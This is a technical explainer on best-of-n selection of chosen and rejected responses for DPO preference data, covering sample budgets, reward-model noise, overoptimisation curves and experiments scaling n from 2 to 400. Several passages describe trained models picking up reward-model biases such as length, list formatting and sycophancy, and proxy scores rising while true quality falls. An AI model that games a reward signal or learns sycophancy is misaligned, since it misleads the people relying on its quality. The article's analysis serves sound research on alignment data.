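# Best-of-n selection of preferred responses in preference data: sample budget, reward-model noise and teacher strength

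## How best-of-n preference pairs are made

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. By the time it starts, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually fine-tuned it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). Training on many pairs makes the model favour responses like the chosen ones.

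In early work, people chose the preferred responses. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now automate the job with best-of-n selection. They draw n responses to each prompt, have a second model score them, and keep the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. The number n is called the sample budget. Developers can try to improve the data by raising n, improving the scoring model, or using a stronger model to write the responses, but these changes may not produce a better-trained model.

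### From one prompt to one pair

To make a best-of-n preference pair, a developer samples n responses to one prompt from the policy, the language model being trained. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely option. A reward model then gives each response a numerical score meant to track its quality. For example, five answers to a prompt asking why the sea is salty might score 8.0, 7.0, 6.1, 5.4 and 3.2. Under the max-min rule, the developer labels the 8.0 answer as chosen and the 3.2 answer as rejected, and discards the other three. Repeating this over m prompts gives a dataset of m pairs. Raising n proportionally increases the amount of sampling and scoring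 but leaves m unchanged.

Five samples per prompt became a common default after 2024. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) drew five responses at a temperature of 0.8 and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring (the max-min rule). They encouraged other researchers to adopt the same settings so that training algorithms could be compared fairly, and were not trying to find the best n. *Icon²* (2025) compared its own way of making preference data with a baseline of five scored responses. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, also started from five, then showed that the max-min rule can stop helping, or do harm, at much larger n.

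### What training does with the pair

The usual training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built on an older statistical model of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of one response winning a comparison depends on the difference between the two rewards:

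$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, $y_1$ has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to about 73% if its reward is one point higher than that of $y_2$, and about 88% if it is two points higher.

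Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method DPO simplifies, uses this model in two stages. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, then train the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best solution to the penalised problem has a known form. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Write $p$ for the probability that this best policy gives to a response, and $q$ for the probability that the reference policy gives to it. Solving for the reward then gives

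$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p}{q} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Substitution gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w}{q_w} - \beta \log \frac{p_l}{q_l}\right)\right]$$

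The subscript $w$ (for "winner") marks the chosen response and $l$ ("loser") the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs in the dataset. Each $p$ is now the probability that the policy in training gives to a response, which changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. Each $q$ is the probability of the same response under the frozen reference policy, normally the SFT model from which training began. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty on drift from the reference policy. Each logarithm measures how much likelier a response has become during training, and the loss falls as this measure rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss can fall even when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

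The reward model's scores determine which response supplies $p_w$ and $q_w$ and which supplies $p_l$ and $q_l$, but they do not appear in this formula. Training therefore treats a pair with scores of 8.0 and 3.2 the same as a pair with scores of 6.2 and 6.1. Each pair's weight in the parameter update depends on the policy's own probabilities. All pairs have the same weight at the first step, when the policy and the reference are identical. Later, the weight grows for pairs that the policy still orders against the label. This is useful when the label is right, but if the response marked chosen is actually the worse one, a policy with the correct ordering gets a harder push towards the wrong one.

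### Who writes the responses and who scores them

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts preference data by whether the responses come from the model being trained (on-policy) or from another model (off-policy). Most datasets called "on-policy" are only approximately so. Meng and colleagues, for example, sampled responses once, before training, so the responses matched the policy at the start but became outdated as it changed.

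A teacher is a different model, usually a stronger one, whose responses are used to train the student. Best-of-n selection from the student can only return one of its n attempts, and a teacher may write something better than all of them. But the student might seldom write such text itself, in which case training would adjust probabilities that have little effect on its own output. Lambert describes practice as still evolving, with developers in late 2024 insisting on some on-policy responses and several in 2025 putting more weight on the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses.

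The scorer in best-of-n selection can be a reward model or a judge model. A reward model in the narrow sense is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Developers train it for that purpose, often on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. ArmoRM, a common choice in this literature, rates a response on 19 criteria, including correctness, verbosity and safety, and weights them according to the prompt. A judge model is a general-purpose chat model with grading instructions in its prompt, and it writes its verdict as text. Developers can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model. Judges have known biases, and Lambert singles out biases toward long answers and toward answers that resemble the judge's own.

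### A current recipe: LLM-jp-4

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe the whole procedure in unusual detail in *LLM-jp-4*. They built a separate preference dataset for each of two open Japanese models, one with 8.6 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Most prompts came from the SFT data, with an additional set on safety. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1.0. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that satisfied the project's licensing rules, to judge the responses. It gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on the safety prompts.

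The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Whole numbers and four candidates make ties likely, so a random draw settled which top scorer to use, and a prompt with several bottom scorers could supply two rejected responses. Filters then removed much of the doubtful material:

- On helpfulness prompts, the best score had to exceed 6 and the gap between best and worst had to be at least 2.
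- On safety prompts, the best score had to exceed 3 and the gap had to be at least 1.
- A pair went out if one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The DPO loss does not include the scores, so the size of the score difference between two responses has no influence during training. The gap filter partly makes up for this by using that difference to select which pairs enter training. The smaller model's dataset held 154,561 pairs and the larger one's 144,131, and Liu and colleagues trained on them for two passes with $\beta = 0.5$.

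gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the reasoning and answers in the SFT data, so as the judge it was grading models trained to imitate it, and a high score may partly reflect that resemblance. The published evaluation compares the finished models with other models, so it does not isolate the effect of using four samples or of any one filter.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (September 2026) describes a similar procedure, which samples four responses from the fine-tuned model, scores them with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and requires a gap of at least 1.0 on a composite score. The two recipes treat length in opposite ways. The Cantonese project required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and used the next-best eligible candidate when the top one failed that test. Because the chosen answer is longer in every pair, DPO can learn to prefer long answers as readily as good ones.

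### How researchers measure the result

Most of the experiments on sample budgets report results on AlpacaEval 2, a test with 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and for each instruction it returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The raw win rate is easy to inflate with longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length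 difference to zero and recompute the average. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested model if both answers had the same length. Under this measure, the same change of prompt raised the baseline model's win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

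The measure tracks human votes well across a leaderboard of very unequal models, but it is weaker evidence about two versions of one model that differ by a point or two. If each verdict were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, though testing both versions on the same instructions cancels some of that error. The correction also adjusts only for length. If the reward model that selected the training data and the judge that grades the result both overrate bulleted lists, for example, selecting more strongly for lists will look like progress.

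### Three things that "less noise" can mean

Researchers often defend best-of-n selection by saying that it makes preference data less noisy. Sometimes they mean that fewer pairs are in the wrong order. In *West-of-N*, for example, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) pair the best and worst of n responses because two responses far apart in score are less likely to have a reversed label than two picked at random.

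A second meaning concerns only the chosen response. Its score is $u + e$, where $u$ is its true quality and $e$ is the scoring error. In the example of the salty sea, suppose that the answer scored 8.0 has a true quality of 6, the runner-up scored 7.0 has a true quality of 7.5, and the rejected answer's score of 3.2 is accurate. The pair is in the right order, so there is no label error, but the chosen response has a scoring error of +2 and a better answer was discarded. This matters because Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the chosen response contributes more to the trained model's performance than the quality of the rejected one.

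The third meaning is the practical one, that the data train a better model. A more accurate scorer does not necessarily produce such data. He et al. had two scorers rate the same four responses per instruction and trained a model with DPO on each set of pairs. One was a specialised reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a test of how reliably a scorer puts the better of two responses first. The other was a general chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was used as a judge and scored 84.0. The model trained on the judge's pairs did better, by an average of 1.4 points across six benchmarks. However, the comparison covers only one scorer of each kind, and several of the benchmarks use model judges, which may favour a model trained on pairs that a judge selected.

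## What picking the highest score does to scoring errors

As n grows, best-of-n selection puts fewer pairs in the wrong order but increases the scoring error of the chosen response. Both effects come from taking the extremes of a set of noisy scores, and a small statistical model is enough to derive them.

### A model with normal errors

As before, a response's score is $r = u + e$, its true quality plus the scoring error. We assume $u$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances $v_u$ and $v_e$. A response of average quality then has $u = 0$, and the reward model does not score too high or too low on average.

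The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, so $r$ has variance $v_u + v_e$. The highest of n scores has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\max}] = k(n)\,\sqrt{v_u + v_e}$$

where $k(n)$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). It is 1.16 for n = 5, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.75 for n = 200. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the close approximation $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$ for n up to 100 million. The double logarithm means very slow growth. Going from 5 samples to 200 costs forty times as much and multiplies $k(n)$ by only 2.4.

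A high score can come from high quality, from a lucky error, or from some of each. When both variables are normal, the best guess divides the score between them in proportion to their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid r] = \frac{v_u}{v_u+v_e}\,r \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[e \mid r] = \frac{v_e}{v_u+v_e}\,r$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this result to explain why true quality lags behind the score under selection. It applies to the winning response as much as to any other, because selection looks at nothing except the score. Putting the expected top score into the two formulas gives the average quality and the average error of the chosen response:

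$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{v_u}{\sqrt{v_u+v_e}}\,k(n) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{v_e}{\sqrt{v_u+v_e}}\,k(n)$$

If both variances equal 1, quality and error each account for half. The table also includes the label error under the max-min rule, which is derived in the next part.

| n | Expected top score | True quality of chosen response | Scoring error of chosen response | Label error (max-min rule) |
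|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.94 | under 0.1% |

In this model, the true quality of the chosen response never falls as n grows. But its score overstates that quality by more and more, even though scores are right on average across all responses.

### Fewer reversed pairs, larger errors

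The label error is the chance that the lower-scoring of two responses is actually better. When both variances equal 1, the quality of a response with score $r$ has mean $r/2$ and variance 1/2. If two responses' scores differ by a gap $g$, the quality of the higher-scoring one minus that of the other therefore has mean $g/2$ and variance 1. The label error is then $\Phi(-g/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It is 31% for a gap of 1 and 0.6% for a gap of 5.

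Under the max-min rule the average gap is 1.6 at n = 2, 3.3 at n = 5 and 5.0 at n = 16. The label errors in the table are $\Phi(-g/2)$ averaged over all possible gaps, not calculated from the average gap alone. Label errors fall as n grows, and Pace and colleagues relied on this effect in *West-of-N*. Most of the reduction comes at small n. By n = 16 only about one pair in 75 is reversed, so more samples can correct very few labels, but the scoring error of the chosen response keeps growing. The rejected response has the opposite error. Its score is the lowest partly through bad luck, so on average the score underestimates its quality.

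Decision theorists call the inflation of a winner's score the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three responses are equally good and their scores have independent standard normal errors, the winner's score will be too high by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly for less reliable estimates.

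In the normal model with equal variances, this adjustment halves every score but keeps the ranking, so the developer would pick the same pair. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, describes the problem as an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. The adjustment can change the decision when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one response scores 3.0 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1. With $v_u = 1$, the adjusted scores are 0.75 and 1.0, so the second response is the better choice.

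DPO does not use the scores, so an inflated score does no harm in itself, except through filters that require a minimum score. The cause of the inflation matters more. If a judge model gives one answer an 8 instead of a 7 by chance, its mistakes on other prompts will be unrelated, and over thousands of pairs they will not push training in any consistent direction. A judge that overrates long answers repeats the same mistake across many pairs, so DPO can learn it. The normal model counts both kinds of mistake as $e$, so it can give the size of the selected error but not how much of it will carry over into the trained model.

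### Averaging scores instead of adding samples

A developer can also spend extra computation on scoring each response several times. If $j$ scorers make independent errors, the error of their average has variance $v_e/j$, and the chosen response has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{v_u}{\sqrt{v_u+v_e/j}}\,k(n)$$

With both variances equal to 1, averaging four scores for each of 5 samples gives a quality of 1.04, practically the same as the 1.05 from scoring each of 9 samples once. Averaging requires 5 responses and 20 scorings, while the larger sample requires 9 responses and 9 scorings, so which is cheaper depends on the price of writing a response relative to scoring it.

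Averaging reaches the same quality as the larger sample, but with less scoring error in the chosen response (0.26 against 1.05) and less label error (about 1% against 3%). This makes it the safer choice if a model can learn the scorer's mistakes in training.

All this assumes that the errors are independent. Running a deterministic reward model twice on the same text returns the same score with the same error. Different reward models can also share a bias, such as favoring length or confident wording, which averaging does not remove. If half of the error variance is common to all scorers, averaging four scores for each of 5 samples gives a quality of 0.91, about the same as one score for each of 6 samples. With 5 samples, an unlimited number of such scorers would reach only 0.95, which a single scorer matches with 7 samples.

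An error that affects the scores of all responses to a prompt equally doesn't change which one is selected, because selection compares only responses to the same prompt. For example, a judge that scores every poem too high by the same amount still ranks them in the same order.

### The distribution of the chosen response

The normal model describes averages. A more general result gives the probability of each possible response under best-of-n selection, for any distribution of scores. Let $F$ be a response's score quantile, the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower. For this response to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score below it, which happens with probability $F^{n-1}$. Any of the n draws could have produced it. Best-of-n selection therefore multiplies the probability of the response by

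$$n\,F^{\,n-1}$$

At n = 5, this weight is 5 for a response at the very top, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.31 at the median. Responses above the 67th percentile become more likely and the rest become less likely. At n = 200, only responses in roughly the top 2.6% become more likely. The formula treats scores as continuous, but text is discrete. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given response in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. If no two different responses tie, it equals the chance that all n draws score no higher than the response, minus the chance that they all score lower.

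The same weight determines how selection changes any trait of the responses, wanted or not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that selection changes the average of a trait by n times the trait's covariance with $F^{n-1}$, measured across the policy's responses before selection. A trait becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses.

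Suppose that 15% of a model's responses contain a bulleted list, with lists in 60% of the top-scoring tenth and 10% of the rest. At n = 5, the highest-scoring response comes from the top tenth 41% of the time, so 30% of chosen responses contain a list. At n = 16, 51% of them do. The lowest-scoring response almost never comes from the top tenth, so about 10% of rejected responses contain a list at either n. If lists do not make answers better, this gap between chosen and rejected responses is entirely due to scoring error, and it grows with n while the label error falls.

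### Best-of-n as a near-optimal policy

Researchers measure how far selection moves a policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability has changed, taken over responses from the new policy. For best-of-n that factor is $nF^{n-1}$, and the quantile of the winner has an average logarithm of $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

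The formula gives 0.81 nats at n = 5, 1.84 at n = 16 and 4.30 at n = 200. It does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. A scorer that ranked responses at random would produce the same weights on its own meaningless ranking and, for any given set of scores, the same divergence from the policy.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked whether any other policy could do better for the same divergence. They measured success by the win rate, the chance that a response from the new policy beats one from the original policy. Their argument has three steps:

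1. The chance that a response beats a random response from the original policy is its quantile $F$. The win rate is therefore the average of $F$ under the new policy, which for best-of-n is $n/(n+1)$.
2. Maximising the average of $F$ with a penalty on divergence is the same problem that DPO starts from, with $F$ in place of the reward. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{cF}$ and rescales, where the constant $c$ depends on the permitted divergence.
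3. Comparing this policy with best-of-n at equal divergence shows almost no difference. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the optimal policy wins about 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%, and it shrinks as n grows.

The proof assumes that the score ranks responses correctly. In the normal model with equal variances, best-of-5 wins 83% of comparisons by score but only about 73% by true quality. At n = 200, the figures are 99.5% and about 94%. Scoring error does not change the divergence, so the policy drifts just as far for a smaller improvement.

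Gui and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the best-of-n policy, so that it would need only one sample per prompt. Their method, BoNBoN, adds two losses. The first raises the probability of the best of n responses, as in supervised fine-tuning. The second pairs the best and worst responses and trains the model toward the exact change in their relative probability implied by the best-of-n distribution, a target that DPO doesn't set. The first loss also works against the fall in the chosen response's probability that DPO allows.

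BoNBoN, tested with n = 8 on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, reached high win rates on dialogue and summarisation prompts with little change in response length. Versions of DPO and a related method, IPO, with comparable win rates changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling average length. Fine-tuning on the best responses alone improved results only marginally, which suggests that the worst response carries useful information. However, the same reward model selected the training responses and judged the results, so its scores were correct by construction. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can imitate best-of-n but does not measure the effect of scoring errors.

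### Rare large errors and errors tied to quality

In the normal model, true quality always rises with n, but this depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the reward model is perfect except for a glitch that adds 10 points to 1% of responses, regardless of their quality. Quality again has a standard deviation of 1, so a response with the glitch beats any response without it. At n = 5, the glitch rarely turns up, and the chosen response has an average quality of 1.11. This average rises to 1.51 at n = 16. By n = 200, at least one response has the glitch 87% of the time, and the average has fallen to 0.83, lower than at n = 5.

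Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study responses whose score exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises without bound, which resembles best-of-n with ever larger n. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With light tails, such as those of a normal distribution, the true quality of the selected responses rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

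In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses returns to that of an unselected response, because an extreme score is then much more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality. A penalty on divergence does not rule out this failure, because a policy can earn a very high average reward from rare responses with enormous errors, which hardly change its distribution.

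To test whether real reward models behave this way, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, a smaller reward model also gave roughly normal scores, while Starling's results were ambiguous. The test measured scores rather than errors, though a heavy-tailed error would usually show up in the scores too. A glitch as common and as large as the one in the example would have stood out among 16,000 responses. However, the test covers only two reward models, and both are now old.

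The theorem about light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They describe a case in which errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only in responses of middling quality. Strong selection then picks nearly all responses from that group, because only those responses can get extreme scores through error. True quality stops rising, even though the errors are neither heavy-tailed nor biased in the usual sense.

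### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation means selecting or training so hard on a score that true quality levels off or falls. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it in 2022. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then applied best-of-n selection with each proxy and scored the winners with the gold model.

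The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted it with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more selection. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

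The normal model can explain the $\alpha$ term. For large n, $k(n)$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and $d$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$, so if the division between quality and error stays constant, the gain is nearly proportional to $d$. The model cannot explain the decline, as Gao and colleagues point out. They attribute most of it to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and quality are linked, because the reward models they examined did not appear to have heavy tails.

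The gold model only stood in for human judgement, and all the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall against an objective standard. They sampled answers to school mathematics problems from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. With an OpenAssistant reward model as the scorer, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, far from the reward model's strengths, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems also rose and fell with two newer reward models of similar size. Lowering the scores of atypical responses kept accuracy at 81.1% at n = 512, which supports the explanation that reward models fail on unfamiliar text.

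Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, true qualities are independent normal variables, and the reward model learns about them from $M$ pairwise comparisons. The largest achievable gain then grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

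where $K$ is the permitted divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further selection has no more information to draw on. Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to $\log n - 1$, the largest useful n should grow no faster than in proportion to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. The theory leaves the constant of proportionality open, because it depends on how much a comparison on one prompt reveals about answers to others.

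Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and n up to 8,192. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score for the smallest proxy closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (a perfect fit would be 1). A straight line in $M$ gave an $R^2$ of only 0.571. The fit to $\log M$ was almost as good as the fit to its square root, at 0.990, so the evidence for the logarithm is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern held when noise in the gold model's preferences changed a third of the labels.

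These experiments all either stop at selection or train on the score directly by reinforcement learning. A developer who builds preference data optimises further by training a policy on it with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, although they use no separate reward model during training. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, the same form that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

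## Raising n from 5 to 400: two experiments

The normal model predicts that as n grows, the chosen response keeps improving and the error in its score also grows. It does not predict how a language model trained on the resulting pairs will perform. Xiao and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole procedure with more and more samples per prompt. An older project, Xwin-LM, ran a shorter sweep with a different training method.

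### The max-min rule with more samples

Xiao and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, were chat models already fine-tuned by their developers. The other two, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, were base models, which the researchers first fine-tuned on a public set of conversations. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 instructions, at a temperature of 0.8. ArmoRM scored the answers, and the max-min rule picked one pair per prompt. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on those pairs for a single pass. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, and the win rates below are length-controlled unless noted.

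The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The middle column is $k(n)$, the expected maximum from the previous section. If scores are normal, the chosen response should fall on average $k(n)$ standard deviations above the prompt's mean score, and the rejected response the same distance below it.

| n | Expected position of the pair | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 23.75% |
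| 2 | ±0.56 | 31.86% |
| 5 | ±1.16 | 45.23% |
| 20 | ±1.87 | 46.88% |
| 60 | ±2.32 | 42.98% |
| 200 | ±2.75 | 43.11% |
| 400 | ±2.97 | 42.01% |

Going from two samples to five helped three of the four models a great deal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 13 points, Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.0% to 31.0%, and the Llama base model rose from 10.7% to 16.6%, but the Mistral base model gained less than a point.

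Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse beyond 20 samples. All three runs with 60 or more samples ended between 42% and 43.2%, while the runs with 5 and 20 samples both ended above 45%, so the drop probably isn't due to one unlucky run. The raw win rate also fell, from 47.9% at n = 5 to 42.0% at n = 400. The Mistral base model declined similarly, Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining, and the Llama base model went up and down with no clear trend.

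The next experiment suggests that this comes from the rejected response rather than from the chosen response's scoring error, even though that error grows with n. Label errors can't explain it, because the max-min rule leaves fewer of them as n grows.

### Seven reward positions

To separate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. (In this section, σ means this standard deviation, not the logistic function.) They then selected seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and the ones closest to μ−2σ, μ−σ, μ, μ+σ and μ+2σ. Any two of the seven can form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response, which gives 21 pairings. They built a dataset for each pairing and trained each of the four models on every dataset, producing 84 trained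 models.

Pairing μ+2σ with μ−2σ gave the best result in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reached 48.18%, about 3 points more than the max-min rule with five samples. Pairs with a small gap in score did badly, and μ+2σ against μ+σ reached only 34.63%. Still, none of the 21 pairings left a model worse than it was before preference training.

They then repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt.

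| Rejected response | Highest-scoring response as chosen | μ+2σ response as chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ−2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ−σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ+σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ+2σ | 28.42% | – |

Keeping the same chosen response but using the response at μ−2σ as the rejected one, instead of the lowest-scoring response, added 7 points in one column and 11 in the other. So the decline under the max-min rule comes mostly from the rejected response. The highest-scoring of 400 responses should have a large scoring error, but choosing it did no visible harm once the rejected response was less extreme.

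Using the highest-scoring of 400 responses as the chosen response did not visibly help either. The highest of 400 normal scores is about one standard deviation above μ+2σ, but it gave a slightly lower win rate than μ+2σ when the rejected response was at μ−2σ. Pan and colleagues argue that more candidates help because they produce a better chosen response. The results from two to about twenty samples fit that argument. At 400 samples, however, the choice of rejected response made a much bigger difference than the choice between the two best chosen responses.

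In both columns of the table, rejecting a response anywhere from μ−2σ to μ gives much better results than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. The table doesn't fully support Xiao and colleagues' stronger conclusion that rejecting at μ−2σ is the key to the best performance. With the highest-scoring response as chosen, the results for μ−2σ, μ−σ and μ lie within 0.9 points of each other, too close to rank from single runs. With μ+2σ as chosen, μ−2σ is ahead of μ by 3.9 points, a more substantial difference.

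Extending the grid to μ±3σ and μ±4σ provides little evidence about positions beyond two standard deviations, because these positions mostly select the lowest- and highest-scoring responses. The lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is at μ−2.75σ on average, so the response closest to μ−4σ is almost always the lowest-scoring one, and the response closest to μ−3σ usually is too. Xiao and colleagues found that rejecting at μ−3σ, μ−4σ or the minimum gave about the same result (44.10%, 43.61% and 43.11%). They took this as evidence that going beyond two standard deviations brings no further benefit, but the three datasets were largely the same. The same applies at the top, where μ+3σ, μ+4σ and the maximum gave 48.26%, 48.11% and 48.12%.

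### Why the lowest-scoring response makes a poor rejected response

Xiao and colleagues explain the decline as overfitting, and give a mathematical argument for it. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They put this gap, $g$, into the DPO loss for a single pair:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The loss is close to zero and almost flat for large $g$. They argue that a larger n therefore saturates the loss, which weakens the learning signal and leaves the model fitting statistical outliers.

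However, $g$ is a difference between reward-model scores, while the DPO loss contains only the policy's own log-ratios, so a wide gap in scores does not lower a pair's weight in the first update. The substitution is easy to miss because the scores and the log-ratios are both written $r$, for "reward". Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the ratings in their own experiments in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

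The results also count against an explanation based on the size of the gap. Under the normal approximation, the gap is 4.97 standard deviations both between the highest of 400 responses and the one at μ−2σ, and between the response at μ+2σ and the lowest of 400. A saturation effect that depended on the gap would affect both pairings equally, but the first gave 49.09% and the second 39.35%. The change of chosen response cannot explain the difference either, because the μ+2σ response did slightly better than the maximum when the rejected response was at μ−2σ.

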